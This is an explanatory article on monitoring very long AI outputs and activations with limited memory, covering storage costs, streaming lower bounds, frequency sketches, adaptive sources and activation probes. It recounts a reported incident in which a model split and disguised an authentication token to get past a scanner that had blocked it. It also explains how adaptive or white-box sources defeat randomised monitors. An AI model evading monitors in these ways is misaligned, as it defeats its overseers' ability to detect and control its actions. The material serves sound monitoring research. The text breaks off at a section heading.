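# Monitoring very long AI outputs and activations with limited memory

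## Why memory limits a monitor of long outputs

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time. The company that runs it often runs a monitor alongside it, which reads the text, or the numbers the model computes while writing, and raises an alarm at anything harmful or wrong. The monitor can hold all of this in memory for a short answer, but usually not for an output of millions of pieces, so it keeps a small part or consults a record that someone else keeps. Bounded-memory monitoring is the problem of working out what such a monitor can still detect, what errors it makes, and how much storage and computation it needs.

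Work on this problem goes by several names. Machine-learning researchers train small classifiers on a model's internal numbers ("activation probing") or prompt one language model to watch another. Computer scientists prove theorems about streaming algorithms, which read a long input with little memory, and about interactive proofs, in which a weak party checks the claims of a strong one. Statisticians use sequential tests, which decide, as data arrives, whether to raise an alarm. No single theory joins these lines of work, and many of the theorems haven't been tested on language models.

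Outputs have grown long because models now work unattended for long stretches. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes actions that unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks". In OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, a developer recounts a test in which a coding agent ran for about 25 hours and used about 13 million tokens. The evaluation nonprofit METR measures a task's length by the time a human needs to complete it. On METR's original chart, the length of tasks that leading models could manage doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

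### What a model computes for each token

Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the vector based on the tokens that came before. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, and the number of entries in it is the model's hidden width.

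A layer uses attention to take earlier tokens into account. For each token, the layer computes a key, which later tokens use to find it, and a value, which is the content they take from it. The model stores these keys and values in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Attention runs in parallel units called heads, and designers often let several heads share one set of keys and values to keep the cache small.

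The running example is a model with 80 layers, a hidden width of 8,192, and 8 key-value heads of width 128, which stores each number in two bytes. The 70-billion-parameter model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has these layers, widths and heads. It is old, but its dimensions are public, and engineers still use it as a reference point.

### The storage bill for a million tokens

The text itself takes almost no memory. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) gives about 17 bits of information per token for a vocabulary of 150,000, and the example's vocabulary of 128,000 gives nearly the same figure. Seventeen bits is just too many for two bytes, so suppose each token is stored as an ordinary four-byte integer. A million tokens then take 4 MB.

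One token's activation at one layer takes 8,192 × 2 = 16,384 bytes, so a million tokens take 16.4 GB. Storing activations from all 80 layers for the same tokens takes 1.31 TB.

For the cache, Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the formula

B = 2 × L × n × d × s × w,

where L is the number of layers, n the number of key-value heads, d their width, s the number of tokens and w the bytes per number. The 2 is there because the model stores a key and a value. For one token of the example this is 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, and for a million tokens 328 GB.

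| Record | Bytes per token | One million tokens | Multiple of the token record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token numbers | 4 | 4 MB | 1 |
| Activations, one layer | 16,384 | 16.4 GB | 4,096 |
| KV cache, all layers | 327,680 | 328 GB | 81,920 |
| Activations, all layers | 1,310,720 | 1.31 TB | 327,680 |

An H100, a common accelerator chip for running such models, has 80 GB of fast memory. Singh points out that the cache alone would fill more than four H100s. By the same arithmetic, the activations at all layers would fill more than sixteen.

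The cache figure depends heavily on the model's design, and the example is no longer typical of the newest models. Per token and layer, the example stores 4,096 bytes of keys and values. Without shared heads it would store 32,768, while DeepSeek-V3, which keeps a compressed form, stores 1,152, according to *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a cache of about 2 percent of a common baseline (two-byte numbers, 8 key-value heads of width 128) at a million tokens. The same cut would bring the example from 328 GB to under 7 GB. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) claims a further cut, to about a quarter of what the earlier Flash model needed while running. These savings don't shrink an activation record, whose size depends on the hidden width and the number of layers. A monitor can shrink that record only by keeping fewer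 layers, fewer tokens, coarser numbers or a compressed summary.

People who train interpretability tools have already had to choose between storing activations and recomputing them. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a project that trained networks to break activations into more readable components, stored activations for 8 billion tokens. One site in one layer of a 9-billion-parameter model took about 100 TiB (110 TB), and all sites and layers of two models together took about 17 PiB (19 PB). The project still found storing the activations more efficient than regenerating them for every training run. *Llama Scope* (2024) regenerated activations on the fly, which saved about 2 TB of disk space but repeated the same computation whenever it trained several tools on one layer. Neither project was a monitor, but a monitor faces the same choice. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels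 and colleagues, 2026) reports that the full set of activations from inputs of up to a million tokens did not fit into accelerator memory.

*KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026) estimates that a year of use by a personal assistant that handles 30,000 tokens a day takes up about 49 MB as raw text and, depending on the model, 0.34 to 3.6 TB as cache.

### Cheap to keep, costly to read

Text is small enough for a monitor to store all of it, but the monitor still has to read it. A keyword search gets through 4 MB almost instantly but misses anything that requires understanding. In practice, understanding the text takes another language model, and a language model that takes in a million tokens at once builds its own KV cache. If the monitor has the dimensions of the running example, that cache takes up another 328 GB. Later tokens also cost more to generate than earlier ones. *You don't need long context*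 (2026) measured costs up to seven times higher on leading open-weight models.

On a long run, rereading earlier text can make a monitor much more expensive. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calculates the cost of a language-model monitor as the number of tokens it reads times one price, plus the number it writes times another. If a run consists of 1,000 messages of 1,000 tokens each, a monitor that reads each message once reads a million tokens. One that rereads the run from the beginning after every message reads about 500 million.

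Text takes little memory to store but a lot of computation to read well. Activations take much more memory, but a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input, can score one with very little arithmetic when the model computes it. Scoring it later requires either having stored the activation or computing it again.

### Four kinds of access

In the incident report on long-running models, OpenAI describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions from an evaluation backend. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token (a kind of password, unrelated to the tokens of text above). The model then split the password into two fragments, disguised them, and reassembled them when the program ran, so the whole password never appeared in one stretch of text. Each step could look acceptable on its own. If the two fragments were half a million tokens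 apart, whether a monitor could connect them would depend on how it was allowed to access the output.

In *one pass*, the monitor sees each item once, in order, and keeps only its working memory, meaning the storage it can write to. *Recursive memory for prediction and generation* (2026) describes the limit using a machine that keeps one of K labels after each item, which takes log₂ K bits, rounded up. If two different histories receive the same label, the machine can never tell them apart again. A kilobyte of working memory allows 2 to the power of 8,000 labels, but there are roughly 2 to the power of 17 million possible texts of a million tokens. The monitor must therefore lose nearly all distinctions between histories, and a good one-pass monitor drops those that don't matter. With the split password, it would have to keep something about the first fragment before anything had shown why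 that fragment was important.

A monitor that makes *several passes* reads a stored record from start to end more than once, keeping its working memory between readings. It can use what it learns near the end of the first reading to decide what to look for in the second.

*Lookup* lets the monitor read any position directly, chosen either at random or because something looked suspicious. A position in a million-token record fits into 20 bits, so the monitor can store a pointer to the first fragment instead of the fragment itself. But if it reads only a few positions, it gets no information about the rest.

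*Replay* means running the model again on the recorded tokens to recompute its activations. With the 4 MB record and the model's weights, replay can recompute any part of the 1.31 TB, using computation instead of storage. According to Kfir and Kfir, the recomputed state matches the stored state only if the tokens, weights, positions and attention pattern are all the same. Even then, the match is exact only in ideal arithmetic, because real inference software can produce small numerical differences. Replay is different from giving the model its task a second time. OpenAI notes that re-running past incidents may not reproduce the same misbehaviour, because of randomness and gaps in the reconstructed environment. Replay avoids the randomness by holding the tokens fixed.

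Three of these kinds of access rely on a record, whose size is easy to confuse with the size of the monitor's memory. Read-only access lets a monitor read the record, possibly many times, but not change it or use it as scratch space. A monitor can have read-only access to a terabyte and a working memory of one kilobyte. Many theorems about small memory apply only to the working memory, but someone still has to store the terabyte and prevent the watched model from editing it. A claim that a monitor "needs ten kilobytes" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what else the monitor can read.

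### Measuring the errors

The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless sequences that the monitor flags, and the *miss rate* is the share of harmful sequences that it doesn't flag. Machine-learning papers call these the false positive and false negative rates. Most monitors give each sequence a score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold, so raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate but raises the miss rate. When harmful sequences are rare, false alarms can far outnumber true ones even if the false alarm rate is low. For example, if one sequence in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor with a false alarm rate of 1 percent and no misses raises about a hundred false alarms for each true one.

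A monitor that watches a run in progress also has a *detection delay*, the number of tokens between the start of the bad behaviour and the alarm. A monitor that checks only the finished output may have a very low miss rate but still raise the alarm too late to stop the behaviour.

These rates can refer to a single token or to a whole sequence, and the difference is large for long outputs. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags a harmless token once in a million. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a million-token run is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. Even if the errors aren't independent, this probability is at most the sum of the per-token probabilities, so a rate of one in a hundred million per token is enough to keep it to at most 1 percent. A per-token miss rate is harder to convert into a rate for the whole sequence, because a harmful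 run may contain thousands of suspicious tokens, each another chance to catch it, or it may resemble the split password and contain no single token that deserves a flag.

Proof systems use a stricter measure than the miss rate. In a proof system, a powerful, untrusted *prover* makes a claim, such as that a certain model produced a certain output, and a weak *verifier* checks it. The *soundness error* is the highest probability with which the verifier accepts a false claim. A miss rate of 1 percent is an average over some collection of harmful sequences, so one particular trick could still succeed every time. A soundness error of 1 percent limits every false claim to at most a 1 percent chance of being accepted, however cleverly the prover chose it, because the probability comes from the verifier's own random choices.

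### Three kinds of guarantee

A *theorem* holds for every case that meets its assumptions, but a language model may not meet them. For example, *Recursive memory for prediction and generation* proves that for one source with just two hidden states, the minimum memory needed grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. Each halving of the error therefore requires a roughly fixed number of extra bits. That source is far simpler than a language model that writes software for 25 hours.

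A *statistical guarantee* rests on calibration data. If we score 1,000 harmless sequences and set the threshold at the tenth-highest score, a new harmless sequence will exceed it with a probability of at most 10 in 1,001, or about 1 percent. This holds however the monitor works inside, as long as the new sequence comes from the same source as the thousand. On data from a different source, the false alarm rate can be much higher. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built a probe to detect violations of written rules. When they held one threshold fixed across different domains, the false alarm rate rose as high as 77 to 94 percent.

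A *benchmark score* gives even less assurance, because it measures a monitor's performance on one collection of examples, which may be easier than they look. Sadhu and colleagues tested a model that only counts words and never sees the rule on seven public compliance benchmarks, and judged four of them solvable that way. On one of the four, DynaBench, the word counter scored 0.982 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while their activation probe scored 0.784. A high score on such a test doesn't show whether a detector applies the rule or has only learned the vocabulary of violations.

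## What can be detected in one pass, several passes or by lookup

A one-pass monitor with S bits of working memory has 2^S possible states. Each new item, such as a token or a command that an agent runs, moves it from one state to the next. A question is easy for such a monitor if answering it takes few states, which is true of many useful questions.

A monitor searching for a fixed phrase only has to store how much of the phrase the latest tokens match. A phrase of 100 tokens therefore needs 101 states, or 7 bits, however long the output gets. This doesn't include the phrase itself, which is part of the monitor's unchanging program. A counter that goes up to a million takes 20 bits, a running maximum takes the space of one number, and the sum of a million 16-bit scores fits into 36 bits. These are enough for rules such as "raise an alarm after 50 failed logins" or "raise an alarm if the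 average score passes 0.3".

A monitor can compare two long passages using little memory if it can make random choices. Suppose an agent prints a configuration file, then prints it again hours later and claims that nothing has changed. The monitor can treat each copy as one huge number, divide both by the same randomly chosen prime, and keep only the remainders. Identical copies always leave the same remainder, and different copies rarely do. *Space Lower Bounds for Online Pattern Matching* (2011) states that comparing two m-bit strings this way takes on the order of log m bits of memory. A monitor that couldn't make random choices would need m bits.

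### Remembering any one of n facts

Suppose an agent audits a codebase and writes n findings, recording for each module whether it passes or fails. Much later, it restates one of them. The monitor should raise an alarm if the restatement contradicts the original finding. No sentence looks wrong on its own, and nothing in the early text indicates which finding the agent will restate.

A monitor that never errs needs at least n bits of memory to detect whether a later statement contradicts an earlier list of pass/fail findings for n modules. With n − 1 bits, it has only 2^(n−1) states for 2^n possible lists, so at least two different lists leave it in the same state. If the output then states that a module on which those lists differ passes, the monitor responds the same way in both cases, even though the statement contradicts only one of the lists.

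Allowing a small error rate does not greatly reduce the memory the task requires. Theorists show this with a game called INDEX. Alice holds a string of n bits, and Bob holds a position i. Alice sends Bob a single message, and Bob must name the bit at position i. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (Roughgarden, 2015) shows how Alice and Bob can play using any one-pass algorithm for the task. Alice feeds her bits to the algorithm as the first part of a stream and sends Bob the contents of its memory. Bob loads them and continues the stream.

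In the audit example, Alice's bits are the findings, and Bob continues with "module i passes". Bob answers "fails" if the monitor raises an alarm and "passes" if it doesn't. Alice sends only the monitor's memory state, so a monitor that works with S bits of memory lets them play INDEX with an S-bit message. Any lower bound on the length of Alice's message is therefore also a lower bound on the monitor's memory.

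Ambainis, Nayak and colleagues, in *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata*, give a short proof of how long the message must be. Let fair coin flips decide all n findings, so that Bob starts with n bits of uncertainty about them. A state of S bits can remove at most S bits of that uncertainty. Bob can also try every position in turn from copies of the same state, and by assumption he gets each finding right with probability p. A yes-or-no fact that he can guess with probability p leaves at most H(p) bits of uncertainty, where

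H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The uncertainty about the whole list is at most the sum over its parts, so at most n × H(p) bits remain. The state must have removed the rest:

S ≥ (1 − H(p)) × n.

For a monitor with a false alarm rate and a miss rate of 1 percent each, p is 0.99 and H(p) is about 0.08, so S is at least 0.92n, and tolerating these errors saves at most about 8 percent of the memory. The bound is still 0.53n at 10 percent error, and it becomes small only when the monitor is close to guessing (0.08n at an error of one third). Ambainis and colleagues construct encodings that come within a few multiples of log n bits of the bound, so it cannot be raised by much.

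Roughgarden proves a weaker version by counting, which makes it easier to see why random choices don't help. Once the random choices are fixed, each memory state determines a set of n answers, one for each position in the list. A monitor with n/10 bits of memory can therefore produce at most 2^(n/10) different sets of answers, far fewer than the 2^n possible lists. For large n, at least half of all lists differ from every available set of answers in at least a quarter of their entries, so the error on a random list and a random position is at least 1/8. *Cores Characterize the One-Pass Streaming Complexity of CSPs* (2026) uses a form of the bound in which Alice and Bob share unlimited random bits, and the message still has to grow in proportion to n. A monitor can use less memory than the bound requires only with outside help, for instance from a prover that sends evidence along with the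 output.

For a language model's output, the memory required is fairly small. If a million-token output asserts one yes-or-no fact every 20 tokens, it asserts 50,000 facts, and 0.92n bits is less than 6 kB. But that figure assumes the monitor has a numbered list of modules in advance. In ordinary prose, the monitor would first have to recognise when two differently worded sentences assert the same fact, and the theorem doesn't account for that step.

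The number of possible facts can also be much larger than the number that occur. *Space Complexity Dichotomies for Subgraph Finding Problems in the Streaming Model* (2026) states INDEX in terms of sets: Alice holds some subset of M possible elements, Bob holds one element, and he must decide whether it is in her set. A monitor that checks whether an agent has touched a certain file before has to solve the same problem. If every subset of a million files is equally likely, the same arithmetic gives 115 kB at 1 percent error.

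Both figures assume that the facts are unpredictable, because the bound depends on how much information the facts contain, not how many facts there are. If 99 in 100 modules pass, independently of one another, a monitor that stores nothing and treats every module as passing is wrong about only 1 percent of them. The 16.4 GB of activations from one layer of the running example are also predictable, since they can be recomputed from a million tokens that hold only about 2 MB of information. A monitor that can use replay therefore doesn't need to store 0.92 of the 16.4 GB to answer questions about the activations.

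### Reading the record again

The monitor needs much less memory if it can read the output a second time. On the first pass, it waits for the restatement and stores the module's number and the restated value. On the second pass, it counts modules until it reaches the original finding and compares the two values. For 50,000 findings, this takes 16 bits for the module's number, one bit for the value and another 16 for the counter. In the game, this corresponds to Bob speaking first. Roughgarden points out that Bob then only has to send i, which takes about log₂ n bits, and Alice replies with the answer. With lookup, the monitor can skip the second pass and go straight to the original finding.

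This works because the restatement gives the monitor one thing to check. With k restatements, the monitor needs either k times as much memory for pointers or more passes, and with thousands of them the saving disappears. The split password in OpenAI's report had no restatement, so a monitor would have had to check whether any two places in the record fit together.

Set disjointness is the simplest problem of that kind. Suppose an output first lists the files an agent must not change and later lists the files it did change, out of n possible files. The monitor should raise an alarm if any file is in both lists. INDEX is the special case in which the second list has one entry. Roughgarden cites the theorem that Alice and Bob must exchange a number of bits proportional to n to solve disjointness, even if they can send any number of messages back and forth.

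*Space Complexity Dichotomies* treats a streaming algorithm's passes as a conversation between Alice and Bob. Alice runs the algorithm on her half of the stream and sends Bob the memory state. Bob continues the run on his half and, if the algorithm makes another pass, sends the state back. An algorithm with p passes therefore produces 2p − 1 messages of S bits each. The messages must total at least of the order of n bits, so S must be at least of the order of n/p.

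A simple method comes within a constant factor of this limit. It divides the n files into p equal blocks and handles one block per pass, using one bit per file to mark the forbidden ones and checking the second list against those bits. Doubling the number of passes roughly halves the memory needed. For a million possible files, a single pass needs 125 kB, while a hundred passes need 1.25 kB each, plus a few counters. Whether the extra passes are worthwhile depends on how much computation each pass takes. A keyword search can easily make a hundred passes over a million tokens, but a language model would have to process 100 million tokens to do the same.

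A monitor with lookup can work with almost no memory. It holds two pointers into the record and moves them until it has compared every pair of items. For a million items, the pointers take 40 bits and there are about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs to compare. This is consistent with the n/p bound, because comparing each item with all the others is roughly equivalent to reading the record a million times.

Searching for two identical items would take about eight minutes at a billion comparisons per second. If the monitor instead uses a language model to judge whether each pair of statements is contradictory, at 100 tokens per pair, it has to read 50 trillion tokens.

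Writable space would make identical items much easier to find. A program that can copy the record and sort the copy needs roughly 20 million comparisons to place identical items next to each other. A monitor with read-only access cannot do this because it has nowhere to put the sorted copy. Sorting also helps only when it places related items next to each other. Two halves of a password, or two sentences that contradict each other in different words, could end up anywhere in the sorted list.

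### Counting with sketches

Repetition is much easier to detect when there is a lot of it. Roughgarden gives the example of finding an item that makes up more than half of a stream, when one is guaranteed to exist. The algorithm keeps one candidate and one counter. The counter goes up when the candidate appears and down when anything else does, and when it reaches zero the next item becomes the new candidate. Each decrease cancels one occurrence of the candidate against one of a different item, and there are too few other items to cancel every occurrence of the majority item. Without the guarantee, checking whether a majority item exists takes large memory.

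The Misra–Gries algorithm, from 1982, extends the idea to k candidates with a counter each. If an arriving item already has a counter, the algorithm adds one to it. If not, the algorithm gives the item a free counter. If no counter is free, it discards the item and subtracts one from all k counters. Each such step removes k + 1 occurrences, the new item and one from each counter, so it can happen at most m/(k + 1) times in a stream of m items. A count is therefore never too high, and it is too low by at most m/(k + 1). With 999 counters and a million items, every item that occurs more than 1,000 times still has a counter at the end.

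Cormode and Muthukrishnan published the Count-Min sketch in 2005. It keeps d rows of w counters and does not store the items' names. In each row, a randomly chosen hash function assigns every possible item to one of the w counters, and many items share a counter. When an item arrives, the algorithm adds one to its counter in every row. To estimate how often an item has occurred, the algorithm takes the smallest of that item's d counters, because other items can only raise a counter.

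The error formula has two parameters. The estimate is never too low, and it is too high by more than εm with probability at most δ, if

w = ⌈e/ε⌉ and d = ⌈ln(1/δ)⌉,

where e is 2.718… and the brackets mean rounding up. The reason is simple. The other items in the stream add at most m/w to a given counter on average, which is no more than εm/e. A non-negative quantity exceeds e times its average with probability at most 1/e, so a single row is off by more than εm with at most that probability. All d rows are off together with probability at most (1/e)^d, which is no more than δ. For an error of 0.1 percent of the stream and 99 percent confidence, w is 2,719 and d is 5.

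The following table compares the two sketches with plain counting for a million tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000. It allows 20 bits per counter and 17 bits for each name that Misra–Gries stores.

| Method | Counters | Memory | Error in one token's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counter for each token in the vocabulary | 128,000 | 320 kB | none |
| Misra–Gries | 999 | 4.6 kB | at most 1,000 too low |
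| Count-Min | 2,719 × 5 | 34 kB | at most 1,000 too high, with 99% confidence |

A monitor has enough memory to count single tokens exactly, so it has little reason to use a sketch for them. Sketches are useful when the possible items are too numerous to list, as with shell commands, web addresses or sequences of five tokens. Count-Min looks worse than Misra–Gries in the table, but it can also subtract from its counts, which makes it suitable for things that start and stop, such as open connections. A monitor can also add together two Count-Min grids that use the same hash functions, which helps when several agents run in parallel.

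The 99 percent confidence applies to one item chosen in advance. Over a million items, the failure probabilities add up, as per-token false alarms do, so 99 percent confidence in all the answers together takes 19 rows instead of 5.

These sketches are suited to detecting an agent that is stuck in a loop and runs the same command thousands of times, or one that keeps contacting the same server. Related algorithms estimate the number of different items in a stream, which would reveal an agent that suddenly opens files all over a system. According to Roughgarden, the memory they need grows with 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error, so an error of 1 percent means a factor of 10,000. He proves that a one-pass algorithm can't avoid this dependence.

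They can't count rare events reliably, because an error of 1,000 hides the difference between a command that ran once and one that ran twice. Other one-pass methods face the same problem in the worst case. Roughgarden shows that estimating the count of the most frequent item to within 20 percent, on every possible stream, takes memory proportional to the length of the stream or the number of possible items, whichever is smaller. The proof uses the disjointness problem. If Alice and Bob each put their set into the stream, the highest count is 2 when the sets overlap and 1 when they don't, and an estimate within 20 percent separates the two cases. A one-pass monitor with little memory can therefore find an agent's most frequent actions, but in the worst case it can't tell whether the agent has repeated any action at all.

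Counts also ignore order. An agent that makes a backup and then deletes the original produces the same counts as one that deletes the original and then makes an empty backup. A sketch also treats two wordings of the same request as different items unless an earlier step has mapped them to the same item.

### Sources that react to the monitor

The 99 percent in the Count-Min guarantee is a probability over the random choice of hash functions, and it assumes that the stream doesn't depend on that choice. Most randomised streaming algorithms make the same assumption. But a monitor that blocks commands, asks questions or displays a score sends information back to the agent, and the agent's next actions may depend on that information. In OpenAI's incident, the model split the password after the scanner had blocked it.

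Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, stress that ordinary feedback is enough to cause this problem, even when nobody intends harm. Each response reveals a little about the random choices behind it, so later items come to depend on those choices and the calculation behind the guarantee no longer applies. For example, an agent that retries whatever the monitor let through last time is an adaptive source.

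A source that chooses its items after seeing a sketch's earlier estimates can make later estimates badly wrong. A sketch by Alon, Matias and Szegedy estimates the sum of the squared counts of all items, which measures how repetitive a stream is. It assigns each distinct item a random sign, plus or minus one, and adds that sign to a running sum each time the item appears. If the stream doesn't depend on the signs, the square of this sum is correct on average, and combining t such sums makes the estimate accurate. Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* that an adaptive source can, with probability 99 percent, push the estimate more than 50 percent away from the truth. The number of items this takes is only proportional to t, so a larger sketch only delays the failure. Random samples and random projections of activations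 also rely on hidden random choices, so they need the same caution.

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues also show how to repair many of these algorithms by changing the published answer as rarely as possible, because an unchanged answer carries little new information. The number of changes needed depends on the *flip number*, the largest number of times that the true quantity can change by a factor of 1 ± ε over the whole stream. For example, the number of different files that an agent has opened can only go up. As it rises from one to a million, it can grow by 1.25 percent at most about 1,100 times, although the stream may have many millions of items.

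*Sketch switching* uses this as follows.

1. The monitor starts as many independent copies of an ordinary sketch as the flip number requires, and feeds every item to all of them.
2. Only one copy is active. As long as the published answer is within ε/2 of the active copy's estimate, the monitor goes on publishing the same answer.
3. When the two drift further apart, the monitor publishes the active copy's estimate, retires that copy and activates the next one.

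A copy affects what the source sees only through when the answer changes and what it changes to, and the monitor never uses that copy again afterwards. Until the change, the source has been reacting to a constant answer from an earlier copy. Its stream up to then is the same as if that answer had never changed, so it doesn't depend on the active copy's random choices, and the ordinary guarantee applies. For a final accuracy of 10 percent, the basic version of the method tracks changes of 1.25 percent, so it would need those 1,100 copies in the file example. An optimised version for counting different items uses only on the order of (1/ε) log(1/ε) times as much memory as the ordinary sketch.

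Ben-Eliezer and colleagues have another method, called *computation paths*, which keeps a single copy of the sketch but makes its failure probability δ extremely small. If the published answer can change only a limited number of times, the number of possible answer sequences is also limited, and each sequence leads a given source to produce one particular stream. A sketch that works on all of those streams therefore works against the source. The memory of many sketches grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so even a tiny δ requires a manageable amount of memory.

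The same reasoning applies to the simplest kind of monitor, which stays silent until its first alarm and then stops the run. The source gets no feedback before the alarm, so there is only one possible sequence of outputs to cover. A guarantee that holds at every moment of a fixed stream therefore holds unchanged against an adaptive source. This is no longer true if the monitor also blocks individual commands or displays scores, or if the operator restarts the agent after an alarm and reuses the same random choices.

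The flip number can be very large for quantities that can fall as well as rise. For example, the number of open connections might go from zero to one and back thousands of times, and each change adds to the flip number. According to Woodruff and Zhou, an adaptive source defeats every small sketch that is a linear function of the counts, such as Count-Min or the sketch by Alon, Matias and Szegedy, when the task is to estimate such statistics on streams with deletions. They also present a robust algorithm for the sum of squared counts that allows deletions and whose memory grows only with powers of 1/ε and log n. The earlier result doesn't apply to this algorithm because it isn't a linear sketch.

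Some questions take more memory to answer when the source adapts. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues report a result by Kaplan and co-authors about a streaming version of adaptive data analysis, in which someone asks statistical questions about a data set, choosing each one after seeing the previous answers. The memory needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size if the stream is fixed in advance, but as a power of the input size itself if the source is adaptive. This was the first known example of such a large gap, and it means that no general method can make every sketch robust with little extra memory.

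So far the source has seen only the monitor's answers. Ajtai and co-authors study a *white-box* source, which also sees the monitor's memory and all its random choices. An agent could be such a source if it can read the machine the monitor runs on. According to Woodruff and Zhou's summary, the main result is that, in general, no monitor can estimate the size of a vector of counts in less than linear memory against such a source. If the source has limited computing power, cryptography makes some tasks possible again, such as recovering a list of counts that are mostly zero.

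Deterministic algorithms make no random choices, and their guarantees hold for every possible stream, including any that an adaptive source produces, even if the source can read the monitor's memory. Phrase matching, exact counters, sums, maxima and Misra–Gries are all deterministic. However, a Misra–Gries monitor that shortens long commands by hashing them loses this guarantee if a source can find two commands with the same hash. Some questions also can't be answered deterministically with little memory. For example, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues note that even approximating the number of different items in a stream takes linear memory without random choices.

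A deterministic guarantee also covers only the exact question that the algorithm answers. A scanner for unbroken passwords can work correctly on every stream and still miss a password that is split into pieces. If an agent varies a command slightly each time, Misra–Gries can correctly report that no single command is frequent. Closing these gaps requires a monitor that interprets the text, which takes computing power as well as memory. Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and co-authors proved in 2025, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no filter with much less computing power than the model can distinguish all harmful prompts from harmless ones.

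## Probes that score activations as they are produced

A language model has to interpret a text to continue it, and its activations contain much of that interpretation. A probe uses this interpretation, so it needs little computation of its own. In the running example, a linear probe on one layer performs 8,192 multiplications per token, while the 70-billion-parameter model performs roughly 70 billion. The probe also needs little memory, because it converts each activation into one or a few numbers, uses them to update a small running summary, and discards everything else.

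How a probe combines its scores largely determines what it can find in a million tokens. On long texts, two probes with the same training but different ways of combining scores can perform very differently, with one missing most attacks and the other flagging almost half of all harmless documents.

### From an activation to a score

Write x_j for the activation of token j at the chosen layer. A linear probe gives that token the score

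s_j = w · x_j + b,

where w is a list of learned weights, one for each entry of the activation, and b is a learned constant. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. A positive score counts as evidence of the behaviour that the probe looks for. An aggregator then combines the scores of all tokens so far into one score for the sequence, which the monitor compares with its threshold.

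Researchers usually have labels for whole sequences, not single tokens, so they train the probe on the aggregator's combined score, adjusting w and b until harmful sequences score high and harmless ones score low. The logistic function converts a score into a probability, mapping 0 to 50 percent, +4 to 98 percent and −1 to 27 percent.

Many probes first pass the activation through a small neural network, which lets them detect patterns that a weighted sum can't. Kramár and colleagues use a network with two layers of 100 units. Several heads can then score the network's output y_j in parallel, each with its own weights.

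### The aggregators

The *mean* is the simplest rule:

M = (s_1 + … + s_n) / n.

The monitor keeps the sum of the scores and the number of tokens. These two numbers are enough for a linear probe, because averaging its scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation. If a neural network scores the average activation instead, the monitor has to keep the whole average, which is 8,192 numbers in the running example.

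An *exponential moving average* gives recent tokens more weight:

E_j = α s_j + (1 − α) E_(j−1), with E_0 = 0.

The sequence score is the highest value that E_j reaches. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic proposed this rule for long inputs in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), with α set to 0.5. A token's influence then halves with each later token, falling by a factor of about a thousand after ten. The monitor stores the current average and the highest one so far. It can use a probe trained with the ordinary mean, since only the final combining step changes.

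The *maximum of rolling means*, from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), averages the scores in every window of w neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average:

R = max over t of (s_(t−w+1) + … + s_t) / w.

This takes w + 2 numbers: the last w scores, their sum and the highest average so far.

An *attention* probe learns which tokens to listen to. Each head computes two numbers per token, an attention score a_j = q · y_j and a value v_j = u · y_j, where q and u are learned lists of weights. The head's output is a weighted average of the values:

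A = (Σ e^(a_j) v_j) / (Σ e^(a_j)),

with both sums running over all tokens. A token whose attention score is 5 points higher than another's counts about 148 times as much. The probe adds up the outputs of its heads.

Kramár and colleagues introduced *MultiMax*, which drops the weighting. Each head takes its highest value anywhere in the text, and the probe adds up these maxima, so it stores only one number per head. Their *rolling attention* probe computes the attention-weighted average inside each window of 10 tokens and takes the highest result. With 10 heads, it stores about 200 numbers, less than a kilobyte.

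### Running attention in one pass

An attention probe can use a running calculation instead of storing every earlier token, even though each new token changes the denominator and therefore the weight of all the others. For each head, the monitor keeps the highest attention score so far, m, a numerator, N, and a denominator, D. N and D start at zero, and m starts at minus infinity. When a token with attention score a and value v arrives, the monitor updates them as follows:

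1. It sets m′ to the larger of m and a.
2. It replaces N with N × e^(m−m′) + v × e^(a−m′).
3. It replaces D with D × e^(m−m′) + e^(a−m′).
4. It replaces m with m′, reads off the current output N/D, and discards the activation.

Suppose the first token has a = 2 and v = −1, and the second has a = 5 and v = +4. After the first token, m is 2, N is −1 and D is 1. After the second, m is 5, N is −1 × e^(−3) + 4 = 3.95 and D is e^(−3) + 1 = 1.05, so the output is 3.76. The formula for A gives the same answer.

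The factor e^(−m) appears in both N and D and cancels in the division. It is there only to keep the numbers small, since e^a overflows a four-byte floating-point number once a passes about 88. Kramár and colleagues use an equivalent version that stores two numbers per head, the current average and the logarithm of the denominator.

This works because the probe's query, q, stays fixed after training. A transformer's own attention computes a new query for every token, so it needs all the earlier keys in the KV cache. A probe with several layers of attention would also need the earlier keys. With one layer and ten heads, storing three numbers per head takes 120 bytes, however long the output gets.

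### Fifty bad tokens in a million

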